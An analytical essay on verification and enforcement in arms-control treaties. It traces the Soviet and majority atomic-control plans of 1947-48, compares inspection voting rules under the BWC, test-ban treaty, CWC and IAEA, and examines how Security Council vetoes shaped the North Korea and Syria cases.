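A report could still have been valuable as a warning to other governments, which could have rearmed, formed alliances or imposed their own trade restrictions without the Council's permission. Acheson considered clear notice of a violation the real safeguard. By that standard, the quality of Soviet-style inspection mattered more than the veto, because inspectors had to find a violation before anybody could respond to it.

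The model is also easier for governments to accept. A government that opens its plants under such a treaty risks embarrassment, but it does not give foreign officials the power to close them. That is a serious advantage when states that distrust each other negotiate, although it comes from leaving the hardest decision to a later vote.

### The rejection of April 1948

Experts from Canada, China, France and the United Kingdom examined the Soviet plan in a joint statement, to which Goldschmidt contributed for France. They objected that the plan would not prevent the diversion of atomic material, offered no effective means of detecting clandestine activities, and made no provision for "prompt and effective enforcement action". The majority endorsed the statement and on 5 April 1948 rejected the Soviet proposals by nine votes to two.

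The experts' standard was demanding because it required controls to prevent diversion. Visiting inspectors can discover that material is missing, but they cannot stop a manager from removing it. An international agency that ran the plant would have had a better chance of preventing this, though its staff could not have held off soldiers. Modern safeguards aim only to detect a diversion early enough for others to respond and to deter it through the risk of discovery. The Soviet plan might have met this lower standard at some plants if the inspectors had come often enough.

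The objection about secret plants was stronger. Paragraph 7(a) gave inspectors access to "any facilities", but the Soviet text did not explain how they would find an undeclared plant. The majority's plan provided for air and ground surveys, and the index to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's three reports separately lists aerial surveys on suspicion of clandestine activities. A secret plant that drew its uranium from a secret mine would have left no gap in the declared accounts. Under Gromyko's rules, investigating such a plant would probably have required information from another government, and foreign governments had little information about a country as closed as the Soviet Union.

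The complaint about enforcement was accurate, since the Soviet text set no deadline for the Security Council to act and gave the control commission no role while it waited for a decision. The complaint was also a little unfair, since the agency the majority proposed could not have stopped a great power that expelled its staff.

On 17 May 1948 the *Third report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* announced an impasse. The Commission's members had held more than 200 meetings in nearly two years and saw no useful purpose in further negotiation at their level.

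Washington then took the dispute to the Security Council with little hope of agreement. *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* (1948), the US State Department's telegram of instructions to Austin, asked for a debate before July, when Ukraine and then the Soviet Union would hold the Council's chair. Washington wanted to show the world that the majority's plan was sound while "laying bare the inadequacy of the Soviet proposals". If the Soviet Union unexpectedly voted for the plan, the Council was to adjourn until further instructions arrived.

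On 22 June the Council voted nine to two for a resolution approving the majority's plan, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Canada then proposed simply sending the three reports to the General Assembly, and the Council agreed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining. According to the US State Department, the Americans had planned to call this second resolution procedural and had worked out how to avoid a double veto.

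### Bombs first or inspectors first

The two sides would have disagreed about timing even if they had settled the veto. Gromyko told the British that governments should conclude the ban on atomic weapons first and that a control treaty "can and must" follow. Goldschmidt adds that Soviet delegates wanted the ban in force, not just signed, before governments concluded the treaty creating the control commission.

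Under the 1946 draft, the United States would then have had three months to destroy its bombs. Diplomats might still have been arguing about the inspectors' rights several years later, and until they agreed, no international inspector could have confirmed that the Americans had destroyed every bomb or that the Soviet Union was not building one. The four experts called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any country to give up atomic weapons without an assurance that others could not make them.

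Gromyko had some reason to want the ban quickly. He told the UN Security Council in February 1947 that a full control system would take time to work out even if the talks went well, and that the United States was meanwhile making more bombs and using them to put political pressure on other countries. He said that governments had agreed to ban poison gas and bacteriological warfare, so they should be able to ban a weapon that was even more dangerous to civilians. The comparison was weak because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but let countries keep stocks of it. A government that signed did not have to disarm and hope its rivals would do the same.

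He also argued that control would be pointless without something to enforce. This is true, but it is at least as good a reason to bring the ban and the inspections into force together as to bring in the ban first. The Soviet Union did concede some details. Gromyko told the UN Security Council in 1948 that he had accepted amendments under which governments would set up the control agency before inspections began, and inspectors would start on mines and fuel plants at the same time.

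This quarrel was not necessarily connected to enforcement. The Soviet Union could have allowed inspectors in before the Americans disarmed and still kept its veto over sanctions, and the United States could have accepted the veto while insisting that inspections come first. But the order of the two treaties made agreement much less likely, because each government thought the other wanted it to give up its main protection in return for a promise. The Americans' main protection was the bomb, while the Soviet Union's, according to Goldschmidt, was secrecy about where its factories and military sites were.

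### The Soviet case on sovereignty and voting

Gromyko objected mainly that the majority's plan would let other governments control Soviet industry. The Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947) reported that in August 1947 he called the plan an extension of the American programme and a threat to national sovereignty. In June 1948 he described the proposed agency to the UN Security Council as "a sort of international trust" in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders.

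The language was propaganda, but it described a real problem. In 1947 many people expected atomic energy to become a major source of power, so a majority that controlled the agency's plants and quotas could have influenced how fast the Soviet economy grew. The Soviet Union could count only on Poland for support, and Goldschmidt writes that this imbalance, together with the American attack on the veto, increased Soviet distrust.

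The Americans had far less to fear from majority votes because they usually won them. The United States Senate probably would not have let an international agency run American reactors if the Soviet Union had controlled ten votes out of twelve. It was therefore reasonable to object, on grounds of sovereignty, to giving the agency broad powers over industry, and Gromyko's plan met this objection by leaving plants under national control.

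His defence of the veto over sanctions was less convincing. In February 1947 he told the UN Security Council that abandoning unanimity would mean assuming from the start that the great powers might break the treaty. Any serious system had to assume that, since the great powers were the states most able to build bombs. He called the idea that the veto might obstruct measures against violators "absolutely groundless", but did not explain how the Council would punish a permanent member that vetoed sanctions against itself.

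Gromyko had a better argument in Article 27 of the Charter, which a separate treaty could not simply override. Austin replied that this was mainly a question of law and that states might agree on enforcement within the Charter but outside the Security Council. Neither man explained how such enforcement would work against a great power. Gromyko also pointed out that someone could break any international agreement, so the possibility of cheating was no reason to reject this one. But one undetected breach of an atomic treaty might give a state the only bombs in the world, and few other agreements carried so large a risk.

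It is uncertain whether Moscow would have honoured its plan. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the bomb programme continued through the negotiations. Goldschmidt thought the Soviet leaders may have offered inspection because they were sure the West would refuse a plan that required American disarmament first. The majority could have tested the offer by accepting the inspection rules and negotiating only over the timetable, but it never did.

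### Goldschmidt's second thoughts

The day after Gromyko presented the Soviet plan, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues at the French atomic energy commission that the chances of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He nevertheless helped write the statement that rejected the plan. He and his colleagues were convinced that international management was better than periodic inspection, a view he later still thought was right, and they did not want to settle for less.

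By 1986 he had chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, and he wondered whether he and his colleagues had missed a unique chance. Their objections, he wrote, would also have led them to reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, while the five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 may keep theirs. By February 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined, and in his view they had done exactly what he and his colleagues once called completely unrealistic.

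He considered the Soviet offer broader than the NPT in some ways. It would have covered every country, including the Soviet Union, and inspectors would have visited uranium mines, which the later safeguards left out. He hoped that serious talks before the hydrogen bomb arrived might have led to a treaty that left two countries with small arsenals, though he did not think either power would have given up the bomb in 1948.

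The comparison is persuasive on inspection. In both systems, national operators run the plants, while international inspectors check their accounts, visit them, and can investigate suspicious cases. Both leave the response to serious violations to the Security Council. The IAEA can impose a few minor penalties itself, such as withdrawing assistance, whereas Gromyko wanted even minor sanctions to go to the Council.

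The four experts' complaint about enforcement was, however, more serious in 1948 than it would have been against the NPT. Under the Soviet plan, inspectors would have worked in the Soviet Union and the United States, and either country could have vetoed sanctions against itself. The five countries that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT are also the Security Council's five permanent members, and the treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards. A country that breaks its NPT safeguards obligations therefore has no veto of its own and needs a permanent member to protect it.

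Delay by the Security Council would also have been more dangerous under the Soviet plan than it is under the NPT. If the United States had destroyed its bombs, the first country to cheat successfully would have had a nuclear monopoly, perhaps for years. A country that builds a bomb in breach of the NPT still faces several nuclear-armed countries, so a slow or deadlocked Council does not leave everybody else defenceless.

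This weakens Goldschmidt's point about the 127 countries. Some of them had allies with nuclear weapons when they agreed not to acquire their own. The NPT also required them to bring safeguards into force within eighteen months of starting negotiations with the IAEA, so the ban came with a deadline for inspections. Gromyko had asked the only nuclear power to disarm before either protection existed.

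## Who can block an inspection

The Soviet plan of 1947 would have let a majority of the control commission send inspectors to a suspected plant. Later treaties differ most in who has to collect the votes when a violation is suspected. The accuser needs enough votes to start an inspection under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, while under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless its opponents find enough votes to stop it. The IAEA's inspectors make most of their visits without any vote, because the state agreed to them in advance.

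### Biological weapons: a complaint to the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no monitoring agency. Under Article VI, quoted in a background paper for the convention's members (United Nations, 2004), a member that finds another in breach "may lodge a complaint with the Security Council", with all possible evidence. Every member promises to co-operate with any investigation the Council begins, but the Council does not have to begin one. A permanent member can veto an investigation, as one did over Czechoslovakia in 1948. During the convention's negotiations, somebody suggested that the permanent members give up their veto over such investigations, but the suggestion was not adopted.

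No government used Article VI until October 2022, when Russia complained that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate within about four weeks. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), only China voted with Russia on 2 November. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

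The draft failed because it was seven votes short, not because of a veto. Several abstaining states said that Russia had offered no credible evidence, and Mexico added that nobody could do the work in 28 days. If seven elected members had voted for it, the three Western votes against it would have become vetoes. An investigation normally falls under Chapter VI of the Charter, so Russia and the United States arguably should have abstained as parties to the dispute, but France and the United Kingdom could still have vetoed the draft.

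The members had to decide in a single vote whether the evidence justified an investigation and whether they wanted Russia to have one. No expert body had examined the complaint beforehand. Norway also objected that Russia had both lodged the complaint and written the resolution on it.

### Sweden's proposal and the talks of 2026

At the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1980, Sweden proposed an amendment under which a committee of experts would establish the facts, on site if necessary, before the Security Council took any political decision. A permanent member could still have vetoed the Council's response, but not the fact-finding. The Soviet Union opposed reopening the convention, and the proposal failed.

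Members later developed a weaker alternative under Article V, which deals with consultation. *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that members acknowledged in 1986 that any of them could request a consultative meeting and specialised assistance without risking a Security Council veto. In 1991 they agreed to hold the meeting within 60 days of a request. Russia used this procedure before it went to the Council, and 89 states attended the meeting in September 2022 but did not agree on an outcome. Members can question the accused state at such a meeting, but they cannot send inspectors to a laboratory without the government's consent. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate an alleged use of biological weapons without a Council vote, but this does not help with a secret laboratory whose products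 nobody has used.

In the late 1990s, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that would have added declarations, visits and independent investigations, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A working group set up in 2022 has resumed discussion of verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, records that delegates in Geneva had agreed on 93.5 per cent of their draft report by the end of August, including text agreed only informally.

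The group is further from an inspection system than the figure suggests. The draft would create another working group to discuss verification. In August the Dutch facilitator offered a list of topics for it, including agents, quantities and equipment, and told delegates that the list did not prescribe too much of what experts should discuss, according to a United Nations transcript. American delegates raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Most delegations supported the report's general direction, but Guthrie also names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected to it in recent sessions.

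The group works by consensus, so any member can block the creation of an inspection right, whether or not it sits on the Security Council. Delegates have accepted each paragraph only on condition that they agree on the whole report, so an unrelated dispute can also block the verification text. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, identifies one such dispute, over whether governments may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the 2027 review conference. For now, a government that wants a compulsory investigation has to take its complaint to the Security Council.

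### The test ban: thirty votes to begin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its Executive Council of 51 states decides on inspections, and none of those states has a veto. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), any member may request an inspection. The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information from the member's own satellites and sensors, or both, so a defector's story would not be enough.

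The accused state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's request for an explanation, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. Approval takes at least 30 votes in favour, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the inspection request. The short deadlines make sense because the aftershocks and radioactive gases that reveal an underground explosion fade.

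Thirty votes is hard to reach because abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. The treaty divides the 51 seats among six regions, and the three largest groups (Africa, North America with Western Europe, and Latin America with the Caribbean) together hold only 29. A state requesting an inspection therefore needs support from at least four regions within four days, often against a state that some of those governments trade with.

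The accused has a harder time stopping an inspection once the inspectors are at work. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless 26 Council members vote within 72 hours to end it (a reversed vote). The accused gets another chance to block the inspectors if they want to drill (for example, to reach radioactive debris underground) or stay beyond the normal 60 days, because each requires 26 votes in favour.

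Nobody has tried these rules in a real case because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only once all 44 states on a list have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring stations operate anyway, so governments can learn of a suspicious explosion, but they cannot yet ask the Council to send inspectors.

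### Chemical weapons: thirty-one votes to stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention has used a reversed vote since it took effect in 1997. Its Article IX gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, to resolve a suspected breach. The requesting member sends its request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and to its Executive Council of 41 states. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and starts preparing the inspection.

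The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The Council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision. If both have seats, opponents of the inspection need 31 of the remaining 39 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if nine members abstain or are absent.

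This rule also protects weak accusations. When the Security Council voted on Russia's complaint, three of its fifteen members opposed the investigation, far short of the three quarters needed to block an inspection under the chemical rule. Some of the ten abstainers would surely have voted no if abstaining had meant sending inspectors to Ukraine, but a complaint that almost nobody believed might well have led to an inspection. The convention's main remedy is to let its Executive Council review afterwards whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should bear some of the cost.

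An accused state that loses the vote can still limit what the inspectors see. It may protect sensitive installations and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and may offer other ways of settling the question instead of full access. The convention's annex on verification allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, although they can monitor vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Factory staff may be able to do a lot of cleaning in that time. A powerful state may also refuse the inspection. The US law that implements the convention lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security, whatever the Council has decided.

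### Nuclear sites: access by prior agreement

IAEA inspections depend much less on accusations. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material, and accepts routine inspections at agreed points in its plants. Other states do not vote on each visit. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) says the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

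Routine inspections are a poor way to find a secret plant, because they take place where the state has declared material. The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, widens the agency's access. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has never declared, though a state that cannot let them in may offer a nearby location or another way to resolve the agency's question. None of this requires a Board vote. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but a government planning a secret programme has a reason not to.

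The agency can also request a special inspection under an ordinary safeguards agreement when it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. The two sides must consult at once, and access to additional places requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the 35-member Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. The Board decides by a simple majority of the members who vote for or against, and no member has a veto. Its decision makes a refusal much more serious, but inspectors still cannot enter unless the state lets them in, which North Korea refused to do in 1993.

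### An accused state with twelve allies

In this example, a state accuses a rival of running a forbidden project. Both states sit on the test-ban council (treating that treaty as if it were in force), the chemical weapons council and the IAEA Board. The accused state also has twelve allies on each of these bodies, who always vote as it would like, and every member attends. The Security Council is too small for twelve allies to be realistic, so there the accused has one, a permanent member.

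| System | If every uncommitted member supports the inspection | What else the accused would need to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: Security Council | Blocked by one vote | Nothing |
| Test ban: 30 votes in favour | Approved by 37 votes to 12 | 8 of the 37 others to abstain |
| Chemical weapons: 31 votes against | Goes ahead, with only 12 votes against | 19 of the 27 others to vote against |
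| IAEA special inspection: simple majority | Approved by 22 votes to 13 | 9 of the 22 others to abstain, or a refusal to open the site |

The IAEA figures include the votes of the accuser and the accused, since the agency's Statute does not exclude either from voting.

So the twelve allies cannot block an inspection by themselves under any of the three systems that have no veto. This assumes that every other government supports the inspection, which is doubtful. Governments with no stake in a quarrel often prefer to abstain, and eight abstentions would defeat a test-ban inspection that had 29 votes in favour and 12 against. On the chemical weapons council, abstentions would help the accuser, because the accused state has to persuade 19 uncommitted governments, within 12 hours, to say openly that the request is an abuse.

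In the Security Council, an ally of the accused can block an inspection alone only if it is a permanent member. If the ally is an elected member, the accused would have to persuade six other members to withhold their votes.

### Why an easy right goes unused

On voting rules alone, the challenge inspection is the hardest of these inspections for an accused state to block. Yet no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. In 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues still described the procedure as going unused when a great power backs the violator.

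That explanation is plausible, but no cases are given to support it, and the convention gives a patron no veto over a challenge inspection. A patron matters after an inspection, when serious penalties may depend on the Security Council. A government that expects the patron to veto those penalties may see little point in starting a public dispute to prove what it already believes.

The right to request a challenge inspection probably deters some violations, but that does not fully explain why it goes unused. The United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and Syria of breaking the convention without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them.

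The procedure is also risky for the accuser. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal to the accused which satellite, intercepted call or informant exposed the project. If the accused then removes the evidence from the site, every member receives an inspectors' report that seems to clear it. The accuser may have to defend itself against a charge of abuse, and under the test-ban treaty a state that makes a frivolous request could lose the right to make further requests or to serve on the Council for a time. Members of both treaties have the same right to inspect, so the accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's defence laboratories.

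Some governments also worry about setting a precedent. No one had used Article VI before Russia's complaint, and the United Arab Emirates gave this as a reason for caution when it abstained in the Council's vote. Norway said it did not want to set a bad precedent. A first challenge inspection would probably meet the same hesitation, and each year without one makes an eventual request look more hostile.

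Governments also have gentler options than a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention urges them to try consultation first, and a member that receives a direct request for clarification must answer within ten days. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can deploy in under 24 hours if chemical weapons may already have been used, and that the organisation can start some investigations itself. When it does, no government has to make the formal accusation. These options are much less useful against a secret factory whose weapons nobody has used, which is the case that most needs a challenge inspection.

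The IAEA avoids part of this problem because its own staff can request access when a state's accounts contain discrepancies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a future AI agency to go further, with unusual computing activity triggering an inspection automatically so that no state has to risk a diplomatic dispute by accusing another. Somebody would still have to set the threshold. If it is too low, inspectors will spend their time on harmless data centres, and if it is too high, operators who know the limit can stay just below it. Governments that want to weaken inspections could quietly do so when they negotiate the threshold, before anyone is under suspicion.

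## What happened when reports met a veto: North Korea and Syria

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 2020 investigators in The Hague concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked a village with sarin and chlorine. Russia, sometimes with China, vetoed Security Council resolutions to protect each country, though in North Korea's case only decades after the first report. Some vetoes blocked punishment, and others ended monitoring. When monitoring ended, other states moved the work to a body where nobody had a veto.

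### What the IAEA can do by itself

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, inspectors who discover a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that there was a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it immediately and report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can take these steps together or one after another, as *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* points out, so it may find a breach at one meeting and report it at a later one.

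The process is automatic in theory because the word "shall" appears at each stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. In practice the Board has a choice. It is only required to report a breach "which it finds to have occurred", so a majority that would rather keep negotiating can put off the finding. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history. But no great power can block a referral that most of the Board wants. In September 2026 the Board sent Iran's case to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

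If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance, direct other members to stop theirs, and call for the return of materials and equipment. Taking away membership rights is harder because the member must have "persistently violated" its obligations, the Board must recommend the step, and the General Conference, in which every member has a seat, must approve it by two thirds of the votes cast.

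These penalties date from 1956, when the diplomats who wrote the Statute expected many countries to obtain reactors and fuel through the agency. Article XII.C refers throughout to the "recipient State". Losing the agency's help matters to a country that has borrowed uranium for a research reactor, but a country that mines its own uranium and builds its own reactors can do without it. North Korea was doing both by the early 1990s. The Board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea on 10 June 1994, and North Korea left the agency three days later. The IAEA maintained that the safeguards agreement still applied, while North Korea claimed that it no longer had to let inspectors do their work under the agreement.

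### Penalties for chemical weapons

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out a similar sequence but gives more power to the full membership. The Executive Council first asks a state to fix a problem by a set date. If the state fails, the Conference of the States Parties may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights until it takes the necessary action.

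If a forbidden activity may seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference can also recommend collective measures to its members. Members might stop selling the state certain chemicals, for example, but any of them could decline. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

When the Conference cannot reach consensus on a question of substance, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. No member has a veto, so the Conference can take away a great power's vote. However, it has no authority to make any government stop trading with that power and, like the IAEA's Board, it cannot order a plant to close while a case is pending.

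### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990, but the agency's chemical analyses pointed to several. Fischer (1997) adds in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, a chapter of the agency's official history, that the United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings of the type used to store nuclear waste. Somebody had tried to disguise them by planting trees. Samples of the waste might have shown how much plutonium was missing from the accounts, but North Korea called the buildings military installations and refused to open them.

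Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, then asked for a special inspection. The table covers the case from his request to the first sanctions. The early dates come from his report, which the UN Security Council published as *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), and the later ones from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

| Date | Step | Days since the step above |
|---|---|---|
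| 9 February 1993 | Blix requests the special inspection | – |
| 25 February 1993 | Board decides that access is essential and urgent | 16 |
| 1 April 1993 | Board finds a breach and reports it to the Security Council | 35 |
| 11 May 1993 | Council calls on North Korea to comply | 40 |
| 10 June 1994 | Board suspends non-medical assistance | 395 |
| 12 February 2003 | Board finds a further breach and refers the case again | 3,169 |
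| 9 April 2003 | Council expresses concern | 56 |
| 14 October 2006 | Council imposes sanctions | 1,284 |

In 1993 the Board took only 51 days to get from a refused request to a finding of breach. The Board also stated that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Security Council took another 40 days to respond, and its resolution imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted for it, while China and Pakistan abstained. The Council's members had declared in January 1992 that they would take "appropriate measures in the case of any violations notified to them" by the agency, and Fischer thought their reluctance to honour this cast doubt on the Council's authority.

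North Korea did the most lasting damage to the evidence the following spring, when it was due to refuel its small reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors wanted the used fuel unloaded in a way that would let them reconstruct the reactor's history and estimate how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused, and in May 1994 it removed the fuel so hastily that the reconstruction became virtually impossible. On 30 May the president of the Security Council called for immediate consultations. When the Board met on 10 June, it could only record that the agency had lost the means to check the reactor's history.

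An interim stop order would have been most useful at this point. The Board had already found North Korea in breach, and later sanctions could not undo the removal of the fuel. North Korea would only have had to leave the rods in place until inspectors had agreed a procedure. It might well have ignored the order, as it had ignored the Board, but it would then have openly broken a specific, binding instruction, and other governments would have been warned some weeks earlier.

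On 16 June the United States proposed that the Security Council impose sanctions in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang the next day, and the talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under the agreement, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors verified the freeze but still could not enter the two suspected waste stores, and Fischer expected them to wait at least five to seven years for access.

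The Council never voted on the American proposal, so nobody vetoed it. China would probably have resisted, and if it had had no veto, the United States might have found the nine votes needed to pass the proposal. It is not clear that an embargo would have been better than the freeze, which stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Few people would have expected a trade embargo to do that, and it might have led to a war in Korea.

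The freeze collapsed in December 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium and the consortium building the reactors stopped shipping oil. North Korea cut the IAEA's seals, ordered the inspectors out and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003. North Korea later announced that it had extracted the plutonium from the fuel it unloaded in 1994. The Council imposed sanctions 1,340 days after the referral, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

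China's veto explains part of this delay. A government that expected China to block sanctions had little reason to draft them. But the United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, and it wanted China to host talks with North Korea, which China did from August 2003. China was also North Korea's main trading partner, so even if the other members had been able to outvote it in 2003, they would have needed Chinese customs officers to enforce the result. A binding resolution would still have had some effect, because it would have made it awkward for China to keep trading normally, but probably much less than the sanctions China voted for after the test.

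### Oil in 2022, experts in 2024

The Security Council tightened the sanctions repeatedly over the next eleven years, with Chinese and Russian votes. In resolution 2397, of December 2017, it also decided that it would further restrict North Korea's oil supplies if the country launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea launched one in March 2022. On 26 May thirteen members voted for an American draft that would have cut the oil supplies, but China and Russia vetoed it. Although the Council had promised to act, the restrictions still required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

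Without the veto, the draft would have passed easily. It is less clear how much it would have affected North Korea, because most of the oil came from China and Russia. As in 2003, the states that could block the sanctions were also the ones that would have had to carry them out.

The next veto did more direct harm. Since 2009 a panel of experts had traced ships, bank accounts and arms shipments to investigate how well states were enforcing the sanctions on North Korea, and had reported to the Council. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel had been looking into evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, so the veto ended an inquiry into Russia's own conduct. The panel closed at the end of April.

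The sanctions remained in force because they had no expiry date. Lifting them would have taken a new resolution, which the United States, France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed. The panel's mandate ran for about a year at a time, which gave each permanent member a regular opportunity to end it. Russia's veto decided the outcome, but the drafting of the mandate contributed. If the Council had created the panel without an end date in 2009, Russia would have needed nine votes to close it. Russia and China might not have agreed to such a panel, but they did agree to sanctions with no end date.

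In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the old panel's work. It published its first report, on military co-operation between North Korea and Russia, in May 2025. No outsider can veto its reports or end its mandate, but it has no standing in the United Nations, and governments can ignore its questions. The old panel included experts from China and Russia, who could delay or soften its reports, but whose signatures made its findings harder to dismiss. Every member of the new team is an ally or close partner of the United States, which makes it easier for China and Russia to treat its reports as propaganda.

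Neither body has monitored the reactors. IAEA inspectors left Yongbyon in April 2009, when North Korea stopped co-operating with them. Their departure was unrelated to any veto.

### Syria: who used the gas?

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under Western pressure, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. The Security Council required it to give up its chemical weapons and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if anybody in Syria used them again. OPCW inspectors soon had reports of chlorine attacks to investigate, but their mandate only allowed them to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, not who had used it.

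In August 2015 the Security Council voted unanimously to create a joint investigation with the OPCW that could assign blame. The Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. On 28 February 2017 nine Council members voted for sanctions in response, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. As with North Korea's oil, vetoes blocked a response the Council had committed to years earlier.

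The investigators' mandate was due to expire that November. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before they were to report on a sarin attack at the town of Khan Shaykhun. They held the Syrian government responsible. Russia vetoed a second attempt to renew the mandate on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese proposal to extend the work for thirty days. At least eleven of the fifteen members supported each draft.

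Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples that other people collected. This was a fair criticism of the quality of the evidence, though the town was in a war zone, and it was a reason to give the investigators better access. Russia did propose renewing the investigation on different terms, but its draft attracted few votes. The investigation closed after the third veto, and for a time no international body was responsible for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

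The United Kingdom and its allies took the question to the OPCW. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to have the organisation's staff identify the perpetrators. Russia argued that the Conference was taking over a responsibility of the Security Council. The argument deserves some weight, because accusing a government of gassing its citizens may be the first step towards using force against it. But an organisation that polices a ban on chemical weapons must be able to determine who broke the ban, and the vote left decisions on sanctions and force to the Security Council.

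The OPCW's new team published its first findings in April 2020, nearly two and a half years after the joint investigation closed. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. A team with an unbroken mandate would probably have named those responsible sooner.

### The suspension of 2021

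The OPCW now had a finding and could use its own penalties. In July 2020 the Executive Council set out what Syria had to do, and on 21 April 2021, 286 days later, the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights. Asharq Al-Awsat gives the vote as 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among those against. The suspension needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got about 85 per cent, because abstentions were not counted. If the 34 abstainers had counted as present and voting, the share in favour would have been 64 per cent and the suspension would have failed.

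Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, along with the right to stand for election to the Council or hold any office (OPCW, 2025). AP (2026) reported that no member had lost these rights before. The decision did not change Syria's obligations. Inspectors could still demand answers, and the Director-General had to keep reporting on whether Syria had done what the Council asked. The IAEA had not managed to do the same with North Korea, which left in response to a lesser penalty. Syria stayed, perhaps because leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt and would not have released it from what the Security Council had ordered in 2013.

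The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government fully disclose its chemical weapons. The government had declared them at 26 locations, but according to AP, the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more. Assad still had not met the conditions when a rebel offensive overthrew him in December 2024.

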